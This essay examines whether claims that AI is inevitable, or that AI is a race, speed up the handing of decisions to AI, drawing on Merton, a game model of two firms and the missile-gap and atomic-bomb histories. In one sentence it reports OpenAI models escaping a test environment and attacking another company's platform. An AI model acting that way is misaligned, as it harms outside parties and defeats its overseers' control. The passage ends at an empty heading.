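# Do claims that AI is inevitable, or a race, hasten the handing of decisions to AI?

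## The claims, and how a forecast can change what it forecasts

Company heads, officials and researchers often describe the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) as something that will happen whatever anyone decides. Some say that machines will take over most paid work. Others say that competitors are racing to adopt the technology and whoever is slow will lose, or that it is already too late to stop. The people who hear these forecasts also make the choices that determine whether they come true. A manager who expects every competitor to replace staff with software may do so early, for fear of being last. A union that expects the change regardless may decide not to strike. Frightening forecasts can also lead to laws and protests. Sometimes a company cites a forecast only to justify what it had already decided.

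Concern about the rhetoric of an AI race predates current AI systems. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the rhetoric and an actual race as separate sources of risk, and thought either might encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They also observed that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced goals for leadership in AI. The main difficulty in studying the subject is that people talk about races partly because races are happening, so finding race talk and haste together gives little evidence of which caused the other.

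### Three kinds of claim

An inevitability claim is a public statement that people will adopt a technology whatever anyone chooses. Mechanize, a start-up that launched in April 2025, makes the claim in pure form. Its aim, as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, is "full automation of all work". In *The future of AI is already written*, an essay that Mechanize published on 6 October, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote: "Autonomous agents that fully substitute for human labor will inevitably be created." They argue from history that inventions depend on earlier inventions, and that once the groundwork exists, several people tend to invent the same thing. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic. They argue that societies also converge without contact, as the Aztecs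 and the Spanish both had irrigation, gridded cities, currency and tax officials before they met. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have given up some technologies. They say countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas were nearly as good, and human cloning because its benefits would take decades to arrive. They think attempts to forgo a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, as nuclear weapons did.

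The history is decent evidence about invention but weaker evidence about use, since two men discovering the same process does not determine when a hospital or a court starts using it. Barnett and colleagues also grant that bans and barriers can delay a technology, and they close by inviting engineers to join them and help accelerate the inevitable. If effort can make a technology arrive sooner, so can anything that persuades people to make that effort.

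A race claim is a public statement that rivals are competing to develop or adopt a technology and that the slower side will lose. *Adopt or Be Undercut* (Ziekenoppasser-Powell, 2026), dated 19 May, argued that directors' duty to run firms efficiently, and then the lower costs of rivals that use AI, make adoption a baseline that "competitive selection progressively enforces", and that firms that do not adopt eventually leave the market. The author is independent and the paper's page showed only 24 downloads, so it is unlikely to have influenced many boards. But the argument is common. Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, collected variants of it in ThePrint's *AI dominance is not inevitable. The argument is both misleading and exaggerated*: advocates tell companies that they will fall behind, teachers that their students will not find jobs, and governments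 that China and Russia are already building AI weapons.

Eisikovits pointed out that AI companies depend on adoption, so they benefit when the public thinks AI is unavoidable. He also cited smartphones as a precedent for reversal, since they had come to seem a fact of life before American school districts began to ban them. The bans are a real but partial retreat, because pupils still have phones at home. His other objection, that AI had not yet shown significant productivity gains for the firms using it, relied on a July 2024 report in *The Economist* and is now outdated as evidence about the agents of 2026.

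A point-of-no-return claim is a public statement that after some near date or event a change can no longer be stopped or reversed. On 10 June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which nothing returns. He based the claim on self-reinforcing loops: AI tools speed up AI research, the revenue pays for more computing, and robots may one day build robots. By July 2026 he had gone further, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," meaning the point at which machine intelligence overtakes people's. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. OpenAI's models had just escaped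 a test environment and attacked another company's platform, but Jackson noted that they were pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

No observation would easily settle that dispute. Altman expects the singularity to happen "bit by bit" while daily life still looks normal, so almost any new ability can count as a sign of it. He also asks society, in the same post, to start discussing what limits it wants, so he isn't telling anyone to give up. Others use similar language to call for restraint. In September 2026 the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted guarantees on AI safety "before it is too late", as Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. According to CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, researchers who fear "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over people's roles,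 say the time to prepare is now.

### Delegation, and three routes to it

In this report, delegating means giving an AI system work or decisions that people used to handle, whether or not a person checks the result. An insurer that lets software settle claims has delegated, even if a clerk signs off on each one. Buying software licences that nobody uses is not delegation, and neither is dismissing clerks and letting claims pile up. The distinction matters because spending on AI, talk about AI and job cuts attributed to AI are all easier to count than delegation.

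A claim can lead to delegation by changing what people expect their rivals to do. A firm hears that its competitors are about to hand their customer service to AI, and it does the same before the technology has been shown to work, because adopting late seems worse than adopting by mistake. This pre-emptive delegation doesn't require enthusiasm for AI, and the firm's managers may privately think the system is not ready.

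Claims that AI is inevitable can also hasten the handover of decisions by making potential opponents resigned to it. Workers, voters or regulators hear that the change will come regardless, conclude that opposition will fail, and drop it. Firms then face less resistance, even if their own view of AI has not changed.

When a claim about AI is used as cover for a decision, it doesn't change that decision. A board that hired too many people can announce that AI has made their jobs obsolete, which sounds better to investors than admitting a mistake. Critics suspected this of the job cuts at the payments company Block. But competitors who believe the excuse may delegate to AI pre-emptively, in response to a decision that had nothing to do with AI.

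### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the general idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He started from a remark by his older colleague W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton's example is an invented bank in 1932, the Last National Bank, which is sound but rumoured to be insolvent. A few depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and by the end of the next day the bank has failed. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a forecast, false or unsupported when someone makes it, that becomes true because people act on it. Merton remarked that this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

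Two parts of his account bear directly on AI. The first is an example in which two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable", each answers the other's moves with defensive moves of its own, and the growing stockpiles help to produce the war. The American alarm of the late 1950s over a Soviet missile lead that did not exist seems to fit the same pattern. The second is what he called the "reign of error", in which the person who spread the rumour can point to the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along. Likewise, if a 2025 forecast of how many firms will use AI in 2030 comes true, that will not by itself vindicate the forecaster.

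In a footnote Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating prophecy, which changes behaviour so that the forecast fails. People who issue warnings generally want this effect. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Huamani reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. The promised bill has not stopped anything, but Coxon's statement about a race at least helped a politician who wanted to end it.

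In a self-fulfilling prophecy, as Biggs (2011) describes it in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, someone believes something, acts on the belief, and so makes it true. This is hard to prove, because an ordinary correct forecast looks much the same from outside. Depositors also run from banks that really are insolvent, and firms also delegate work to AI because the AI does it well. The test is whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different and everything else the same. Biggs applied this test to Merton's leading example, the belief of white Americans that Black Americans were less intelligent, which Merton thought had led them to withhold schooling and so produce the evidence for their belief. Biggs suspected that the belief was largely a rationalisation of hatred and fear, in which case it served as cover for withholding schooling, and correcting it would not have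 led white Americans to provide more.

Merton required the belief to be false at the start. This condition is difficult to apply to forecasts about AI, because a statement made in 2025 about firms in 2030 is hard to call true or false at the time. Biggs instead required the belief to be "arbitrary", meaning that a different belief would have created a different reality. He also required at least some of those involved to misunderstand the cause and think their belief merely reflects the facts. This second requirement seems less important for delegation, because a director may understand that fear of rivals is driving the whole industry and still have good reason to be afraid.

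### A model of two firms

Whether such fear reinforces itself depends on what firms stand to gain and lose. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that each decide whether to build new weapons without seeing the other's choice. Each knows its own cost of building but only the probabilities of the other's possible costs. The same structure fits two firms deciding whether to delegate decisions to AI. Delegating costs a firm c, which covers the software, the mistakes of an unproven system and disputes with staff. A firm gains m if it alone delegates and loses d if only its rival does.

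| | Rival delegates | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Firm delegates | −c | m − c |
| Firm holds back | −d | 0 |

Let p be the firm's estimate of the chance that its rival delegates. On average, delegating then brings (1 − p)m − c and holding back brings −pd, so the firm delegates if c is below m + p(d − m). Suppose that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across firms. The share of firms with costs below any cut-off then equals the cut-off, so m + p(d − m) is the share that delegates when firms expect a share p to do so. Expected and actual delegation match only in equilibrium, where no firm has reason to revise its belief or its choice.

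When d − m is positive, each firm's delegating raises the other's incentive to delegate, and economists call the choices strategic complements. When it is negative, each firm's delegating lowers that incentive, and the choices are strategic substitutes.

Baliga and Sjöström assumed that m is a little above zero and that d is larger than any firm's cost. If m = 0.05 and d = 1.2, 5% of firms would delegate even if they were sure that their rivals would not. Knowing this, slightly less eager firms delegate too, which raises the share to 11%, then 17%, then 25%, until everyone has joined at the tenth step. Each firm thought it very unlikely that its rival was one of the eager 5%, yet in the only equilibrium all delegate, and all are worse off than if none had. If firms reason through the whole chain at once, a race claim adds nothing. If they move one step at a time, responding to what others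 did last time, a claim that convinces them that 80% of rivals will delegate only hastens the outcome, with everyone joining by the second step instead of the tenth.

Small departures from those assumptions give claims more to do, or less. The following three sets of numbers all break the paper's conditions somewhere.

If m stays at 0.05 but d falls to 0.9, the tenth of firms with the highest costs would hold back even if certain that their rivals would delegate. Only 5% would still delegate if sure that the rival held back. Delegation by the more eager firms again leads less eager ones to delegate, but now it stops spreading at a third of firms. If a widely believed claim lifts p to 0.8, delegation jumps to 73%, and a forecast of 80% looks nearly right. Firms then notice that fewer rivals delegated than they had expected, so 67% delegate next time and 62% after that. The share drifts slowly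 back towards a third and is still 43% after ten rounds. Biggs described investment bubbles in similar terms, since new money pays the early investors and confirms the promise of high returns for a while.

The drift back also assumes that firms can undo what they did. A firm that has dismissed its experienced staff and lost their knowledge may not be able to. If no firm can go back, the share stays at 73%, and a mistaken belief that lasted one round has a permanent effect.

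Now let m be −0.1 and d be 1.2. Delegating alone harms a firm beyond the cost of doing so, perhaps because the system makes errors and customers go to the rival, but lagging behind a rival that has delegated harms it far more. If no firm expects others to delegate, none does, and that can last. The tipping point is an expected share of one third. If firms expect 30% of rivals to delegate, slightly fewer than 30% do, and the share falls to zero over nine rounds. If they expect 40%, slightly more than 40% do, and after nine rounds every firm has delegated. If a claim raises p to 0.8, 94% of firms delegate at once and the rest follow in the next round. As with Merton's bank, the forecast was false when it was made, since no firm would have moved without it, and it came true. Each firm has paid its cost and gained nothing on its rival, and none can go back alone without losing 1.2.

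Merton doubted that telling people the truth would end such circles, and pointed instead to deposit insurance. American bank suspensions averaged 635 a year in the 1920s and 2,276 a year around the 1929 crash, then fell to 28 a year in the twelve years after the federal government began to insure deposits. Insurance meant that depositors had less to lose by leaving their money in the bank when others withdrew theirs. The equivalent in the model is a lower d. Once d is below 1, with m still at −0.1, no firm ends up delegating, even if all firms expect 80% of their rivals to delegate.

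With m = 0.5 and d = 0.2, a firm gains most by delegating while its rival does not, and loses little by lagging. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 now cuts delegation from 44% to 26%, because delegating gives a firm less advantage when many rivals do it too. A confident forecast of mass adoption therefore reduces adoption, at least until firms see how few have delegated and the share settles at about 38%.

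Real race claims, though, carry two messages: that rivals are adopting, which raises p, and that the slow will lose, which raises the d that managers believe in. If the managers in the last example also come to believe that d is 0.8, delegation rises from 44% to 74% instead of falling. So an "adopt or be undercut" claim can speed up delegation even where firms would otherwise delegate less when they expected more rivals to adopt, provided that managers believe both messages.

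Resignation lowers c, the cost of delegating. Suppose, in the example with m = 0.05 and d = 0.9, that strikes and public anger add 0.03 to every firm's cost. The equilibrium share is then 13%. If the opponents become convinced that they cannot win and stop, it rises to 33%. This small change in cost has a large effect because each firm that delegates encourages others to do the same. The effect also lasts longer than that of a scare about rivals, because firms can correct a wrong belief about their rivals by watching them, whereas people who have stopped resisting get no evidence about what resistance would have achieved.

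Talk can also make an arms race less likely. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two players exchange messages before choosing whether to arm. If few players would arm regardless of what the other did, these messages can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero. Moderately aggressive players do best by sounding hawkish, which identifies them as people who would hold back if the other side did, so when two of them meet, both hold back. This works because the players learn something about each other's intentions from the messages. A buyer learns nothing about what a rival will do from a forecast by a company that sells AI.

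None of this applies if m and d each exceed most firms' costs. Those firms delegate whatever they believe about the others, so neither alarming nor soothing talk affects their choice. Much of the disagreement about AI races is over whether m and d are that large. People who call the race real often mean that the gain from going first and the loss from lagging are both big and certain, while people who blame the rhetoric mean that the gain is modest or doubtful and that most firms or states would wait if they trusted the others to wait.

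### Four tests

The model shows what could happen, but it contains no evidence that it does happen. Finding out whether a claim hastened delegation in an actual case requires tracing the steps in order.

1. Did the people who decided believe the claim? Their public statements are poor evidence, since a person using the claim as cover would make the same ones. Private memoranda, testimony and money staked on the forecast are better.
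2. Did the claim change the decision? This is Biggs's counterfactual. The ideal is an experiment in which some managers hear the claim and others do not. Failing that, one looks for plans that predate the claim, or for similar firms that never took it seriously and did the same thing anyway.
3. Did the decision delegate work, or end resistance to delegating it? A government frightened by talk of a race may answer with spending, export controls or more staff, without handing a single judgement to a machine.
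4. Did the result make the claim truer for others? A firm can delegate because of a false forecast and have no effect on anyone else. For the prophecy to fulfil itself, rivals must notice and respond in kind, or the next group of opponents must find its position weaker. The fourth test is the hardest to apply, because it needs evidence about people other than those who made the decision, and because rivals who notice may also hold back, as they do in the model when d is smaller than m.

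## The missile gap and the German bomb: racing a rival who was not racing

The American "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is probably the best-documented case of a false race claim that powerful people believed. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. For the next four years many American officers, analysts and senators thought the Soviet Union was building ICBMs so fast that it could soon destroy the American bomber force on the ground. In fact the United States was ahead. The government has since declassified the forecasts and much of the quarrel over them, so we can compare what these people believed with what the Soviet Union had and what the United States bought.

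### Five hundred missiles

President Dwight Eisenhower had already asked a group of outside experts, the Gaither committee, how to improve warning of an attack and protect civilians. Its secret report of 7 November 1957 warned that American bombers were dangerously exposed, and the press soon reported its main points, in one case under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". Five days after the report, the intelligence agencies forecast in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 500 working ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash effort. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

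The figure of 500 came from an earlier mistake about bombers. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and documents, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traced the figure. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers flying past at a Moscow air show. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed and projected some 500 by the early 1960s. American planners also thought the Soviet Union would need roughly that many to attack the United States, and the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to do so.

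Economists at the CIA then noticed that the tail numbers on the planes ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was building in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so the estimate of output was about double the real figure. The CIA and the Air Force were still arguing when Sputnik went up. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence then dropped its bomber forecast and applied the same figure of 500 to missiles. Nobody had solid evidence for the new forecast either, but it left the assumption about Soviet aims intact.

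Contrary evidence appeared within a year. By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had test-fired only six ICBMs, while American manufacturers expected a missile to need at least twenty test firings before it was ready for use. But a lack of detected tests could mean either a slow programme or poor spying, and the CIA waited more than a year before giving up the old figures. The next joint forecast came out in February 1960, two months late and full of dissenting footnotes. The table compares it and the June 1961 forecast with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had, as CIA analysts later worked out.

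| Middle of | Joint forecast, Feb. 1960 | Air Force, Feb. 1960 | Joint forecast, June 1961 | Air Force, June 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 300 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |

The June 1961 figures for 1961 are estimates of what the Soviet Union had that month rather than forecasts, and the lowest is twelve times too high.

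In August 1960, between the two forecasts in the table, the agencies stopped trying to agree on a single forecast. For the middle of 1963 the CIA expected 400 Soviet ICBMs, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. All of them had much the same evidence. A large Soviet force would have justified a large force of American missiles and bombers under the Air Force, paid for partly with money that the Army and Navy wanted. The estimates fall in the order one would expect from those interests, although even the Army and Navy expected more than twice as many missiles as the Soviet Union built.

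Photographs settled the question of whether there was a missile gap. U-2 spy planes had been crossing the Soviet Union since 1956, but they never covered all the places where missiles might be, and the Soviet Union shot one down on 1 May 1960. That August, a CORONA spy satellite brought back more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the gap was a hoax. On 21 September 1961 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force still dissented. Reaching that estimate had taken nearly four years because only pictures of every likely site could show that there were no missiles there.

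### How "could" became "will"

The estimates of 1957 and 1958 described how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it tried. Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staffer, pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that people then compared these estimates with the number of missiles the United States planned to deploy. Comparing one side's maximum with the other side's plans will produce a gap in almost any competition, even when neither side is hurrying.

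In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, and that the new estimate described what Soviet leaders would probably do rather than what they could do. This was a better method, but the change looked like a trick. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing on 29 January by demanding to know why the government had made it, and his committee's counsel questioned Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA. Senators had heard for two years what the Soviet Union could do, and they took the lower number as evidence of complacency.

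Several people stood to gain from a higher estimate of Soviet missiles. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington in 1958 that the Soviet Union was running many more tests than the CIA had reported. An interagency committee investigated and found no evidence for this; Lanphier's informants may have counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Symington, who wanted to be president, took the charge to Eisenhower anyway. Khrushchev also gained, or thought he did. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. When Khrushchev's son asked why he exaggerated, he answered, "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

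John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 campaign for president. Day's *Of myths and missiles* uses a declassified letter to show that Dulles briefed him for two hours on 23 July 1960, including on Soviet missiles, although Kennedy's defenders sometimes say that nobody had shown him the intelligence. In October he was still saying on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in the early 1960s. This doesn't prove bad faith, because when he asked Dulles how the American side stood, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department, and the CIA was still expecting hundreds of Soviet missiles. Day thinks that Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force while the uncertainty lasted.

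Many people believed the claim, some because they saw only part of the evidence. After 1958, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, received only Air Force figures. They checked their conclusions against a range of 150 to 250 Soviet missiles, which they thought was cautious, without knowing that other agencies expected as few as 50. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst there, later recalled that he and a colleague had not joined RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. Eisenhower, by contrast, had asked an aide in 1958 to find out what had become of the earlier bomber gap, and after hearing the answer he felt safe in resisting claims of a missile gap.

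### What the United States built, and why

Eisenhower's government already had Atlas missiles on order when Sputnik went up, so the false belief did not produce the first American ICBMs, the first of which was ready in September 1959. But the Soviet successes did speed up American weapons work. Bird and Bird report that the government immediately began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes and provided new money for science and students.

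The size of the eventual force is harder to explain by the missile gap. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that when he became Kennedy's defence secretary in January 1961, he made closing the gap his first priority. After three or four weeks he found that the United States was ahead, with some 6,000 warheads of all kinds against about 300 Soviet ones. He may have simplified the story, since the intelligence agencies' estimate that June still allowed for 100 Soviet ICBMs. He told reporters what he had found, thinking he was off the record, and Republicans asked, perhaps jokingly, for the election to be rerun.

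The United States kept buying missiles after the September 1961 estimate. In November 1962 McNamara recommended a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. One general wanted 10,000 and the Air Force chief wanted 3,000. Carl Kaysen, on the White House staff, thought about 400 would do, and McNamara later said Kaysen may well have been right. McNamara reasoned that missiles ordered in 1962 would enter service five to seven years later, and nobody could know how many the Soviet Union would have by then. He therefore planned for what he called the "most probable worst case". That December he advised Kennedy to take whatever number a reasonable person would think necessary, "and double it and buy it".

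So the officials who bought the 1,000 missiles had stopped believing in the gap. They still planned for the worst case, which meant treating what a rival could build as what it would build. Politics probably played some part too. Congress was pressing for more weapons, and an administration that had campaigned on American weakness would have had trouble settling for 400. That is a guess, but McNamara's own figures don't fit well with the claim that strategy required 1,000. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) said that 400 one-megaton weapons landing on the Soviet Union would destroy more than a third of its people and half its industry. The American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons.

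The speech is best known for a different passage, which Michael Krepon quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). In it, McNamara said that a build-up by either side, or even a realistic possibility of one, "necessarily" sets off a reaction by the other. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race". McNamara was describing his own mistake as much as anybody else's, and in the same speech he endorsed a limited missile defence, ostensibly against China, which was the kind of step he had warned about.

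Soviet actions in the 1960s only partly support his view. The Soviet Union had 4 launchers in 1961 and 91 two years later. An article in The New Republic, written while McNamara was in office and the United States had 800 Minutemen, wrongly remarked that the Russians "seem to have dropped right out of the arms race". McNamara put the Soviet force at the end of the decade at perhaps 1,500 to 1,800 warheads, about five or six times its size in 1961.

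American missiles surely gave Soviet planners a reason to build, but they already had others. The missile that replaced their clumsy first ICBM was on the test pad by October 1960, before Kennedy's election, and Penkovskiy had warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles because so many people were working on them. Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's studies of how vulnerable the bombers were, dismissed the action-reaction idea as a "portentous tautology". Harold Brown, defence secretary in the late 1970s and a supporter of arms control, said that the Soviets built both when America built and when it slowed down. The word "necessarily" was too strong, since for the first few years after 1957 the Soviet Union watched a large American effort and did not rush to match it.

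### When an outsider's message can start a fight

Leaks, speeches and boasts were common throughout the missile gap, and *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) analyzes when such public talk should have any effect. It extends Baliga and Sjöström's earlier arming game, in which a leader has a private cost c of arming, a gain m from arming alone and a loss d from being caught unarmed. The 2012 paper adds an outsider, an "extremist" in one of the two countries, who knows his own leader's cost and whose aims everybody knows. A hawkish extremist wants his own leader to arm and the foreign leader to hold back, but he can only make a costless, non-binding public statement.

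An extremist's provocation can work even though everyone knows his motives. It works when the two sides' choices are strategic complements, with d larger than m. If his leader is sure to arm, or would never arm, a provocation only makes the foreign leader more aggressive, so the extremist keeps quiet. He speaks up when his leader is wavering and would arm only out of fear. The foreign leader knows this, so when he hears the provocation he infers that the other leader is about to arm out of fear. He then arms too, unless his costs are very high. The wavering leader expects this and arms as well, so both leaders' expectations are correct.

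Suppose that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with m at 0.1 and d at 0.6. Without an extremist, each side arms 20% of the time. With one, the extremist provokes whenever the home leader's cost lies between about 0.22 and 0.4, and then the home leader always arms and the foreign leader arms 60% of the time. When there is no provocation, the foreign leader learns that the home leader's cost is outside that range. Leaders within the range would all have stayed peaceful without an extremist, so ruling them out makes the home leader look more likely to arm, and the foreign leader arms slightly more often than before, 23% of the time. Overall, the home leader arms 40% of the time and the foreign leader 30%, and the chance that neither arms falls from 64% to 46%. Both leaders are worse off, however hawkish they are.

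With strategic substitutes, where m is larger than d, the hawk has no influence. Any message that made the foreign leader more aggressive would make the hawk's own leader back down, which is the opposite of what the hawk wants. He would therefore always send the calming message, and a message that never varies conveys no information. A pacifist does have influence in this case, because a peace rally emboldens the foreign leader and so frightens the home leader into holding back. With strategic complements, the pacifist has no influence.

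The missile gap fits this model only loosely. The model's provocateur reveals something true about his own side, whereas the Air Force and Symington spread something false about the other side and frightened Americans directly, without the Soviet Union having to react first. Khrushchev's boasting fits the model better. Bluffing about strength works if a frightened opponent backs down, as happens when the two sides' choices are strategic substitutes. The Americans treated the choices as strategic complements and responded by building more missiles.

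Real listeners may also be less careful than those in the model. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, ran a laboratory experiment in which a third player, who had private information and a stake in the outcome, sent a public message to two players in conflict. The senders did not use their messages strategically, yet hawkish messages made hawkish choices more likely and dovish messages made them less likely. The players responded in much the same way whatever the sender's incentives. Evdokimov and Garfagnini thought the message acted as a focal point, something each player could expect the other to go by. If that holds outside the laboratory, a race claim can shift behaviour even when everyone knows the speaker benefits from it, and even in games where the theory predicts no effect.

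### The German bomb

The other race against a rival who was not racing took place during the Second World War. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilárd, warning that a nuclear chain reaction could make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had been the first to split the uranium atom and Germany had a nuclear research programme. Szilárd and others who had fled the Nazis could imagine nothing worse than a German monopoly on the bomb.

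Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, and in its peak year the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American national output. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a comparable effort. German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers. Germany had therefore left the race before the Americans achieved their first chain reaction that December.

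Late in 1944, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working on the bomb at Los Alamos, learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb. He resigned, and no other scientist left the project for that reason. According to Ellsberg, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told the others why he was leaving. Secrecy can't fully explain why they stayed, though, because by then it was fairly clear to many at Los Alamos that Germany would not build a bomb. In 1985, Rotblat thought that most had stayed out of scientific curiosity, to see whether the bomb would work. Some believed it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. Szilárd did object, and in July 1945 he and about 70 others signed a petition urging that the bomb not be used on Japan before Japan had the chance to surrender, but the petition never reached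 President Truman.

### Belfield's warning

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on catastrophic risks, used the two episodes to warn about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. In both cases, he argued, brilliant and well-meaning people convinced themselves that they were racing a totalitarian enemy, and mainly brought forward a dangerous technology, by perhaps ten years for nuclear weapons and five for ICBMs. He feared that AI researchers would one day see an "AGI gap" and campaign for a national sprint. He advised making sure that a race is real before joining it and being suspicious when officials insist on secrecy, and he reminded scientists that no sprint can happen without them. He noted that RAND in the 1950s, with its long hours, high pay for the young and sense of secretly saving the world, would feel familiar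 to people working on AI risk.

The five-year estimate for ICBMs looks too high. The Soviet Union had tested one, and the United States was already developing Atlas, before anyone in Washington spoke of a missile gap. The false belief in a gap, which took hold late in 1957, could have enlarged the force that followed, but it could hardly have made Atlas, which was ready in 1959, arrive five years sooner. The ten-year estimate for the atomic bomb is more plausible, because few governments would have spent so much on an unproven weapon in peacetime, but it is still a guess.

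A more basic reply is that Belfield was judging with hindsight. People in 1939 did not know what Germany would decide in 1942. If the loss from letting Hitler have the only bomb was a hundred times the cost of building one first, then a one in a hundred chance that he would succeed was enough to justify starting. On that reasoning, the Manhattan Project was a sound decision that turned out to be unnecessary, and calling it a mistake wrongly judges the decision by its outcome. Belfield largely accepted this, and had already said that the scientists were arguably right to begin.

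Sometimes the rival is racing too. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American forecasters had expected it to take about ten, so in that case the error was complacency. Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that American restraint would not have stopped work on it, because Stalin's circle would have seen restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. An adviser who had learned from the German bomb to doubt every race would have been wrong about both Soviet programmes.

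Other examples support Belfield. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed that the United States was secretly cheating on the treaty banning such weapons, though President Nixon had closed the American programme. Nobody seems to have counted systematically how often states overestimate and underestimate their rivals, so these cases cannot show which error is more common. Overestimates may be more common because generals and contractors earn money from them, but the Soviet atomic bomb shows that states sometimes underestimate their rivals too.

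Only the part of Belfield's argument about information holds up. If racing is a reasonable bet under uncertainty, then finding out whether the rival is racing is very valuable, and a satellite programme costs far less than a thousand missiles. But the information helps only if it changes what people do. The Americans learned the truth about Germany in 1944 and about Soviet missiles in 1961, and both times they carried on. The case for starting a race under uncertainty no longer applied once the uncertainty had gone, but by then the people involved had found other reasons to continue.

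### Belief, effect and delegation

Only some of the people who made the decisions believed the claims. The atomic scientists and the RAND analysts did, and two of the analysts were convinced enough to pass up a pension. Eisenhower did not, and McNamara stopped believing them within weeks of taking office. The evidence about Kennedy is ambiguous. Some of the claims also served as a pretext, most obviously for Air Force budgets, although McNamara insisted that the Air Force had made its estimates in good faith.

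The claims changed some decisions. Fear of Germany was the main reason leading physicists joined the bomb project, and without them it would have gone slowly or not at all. But Roosevelt approved the project two years after Einstein's letter, when the United States was close to entering the war and would have had other reasons to want the bomb. Alarm over Sputnik and the missile gap sped up American programmes between 1957 and 1960. But the order for 1,000 Minuteman missiles came after belief in the missile gap had collapsed, and worst-case planning and pressure from the Air Force and Congress explain it better.

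Neither claim led anyone to delegate decisions. These were races to build weapons, and people kept the decisions about using them. In the early 1960s, the government bought missiles by the hundred but also gave the president more control over them. McNamara, horrified that the existing war plans would launch almost everything at once, had the missiles and plans altered so that a president could hold forces back or change their targets. He recalled in the WGBH interview that he had advised Kennedy that if a general ever rang to say a Soviet bomb had destroyed a city, the two of them should first fly out and look at the damage. The government could evidently race to build weapons without handing over judgement. A firm or an army that adopts AI because of a race claim is in a different position, because its rivals are supposedly racing to hand decisions over.

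The German case is the stronger example of a claim becoming truer because people acted on it. Germany never raced, but the American bomb gave Stalin a powerful reason to build one, and spies inside the Manhattan Project supplied his scientists with much of what they needed. By 1949 the United States had a nuclear rival, though it was the Soviet Union rather than Germany. The missile case is less certain. The Soviet Union did eventually build missiles in large numbers, but its second-generation ICBM was in testing before the United States ordered its thousand Minutemen.

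## When workers are told that a technology is inevitable

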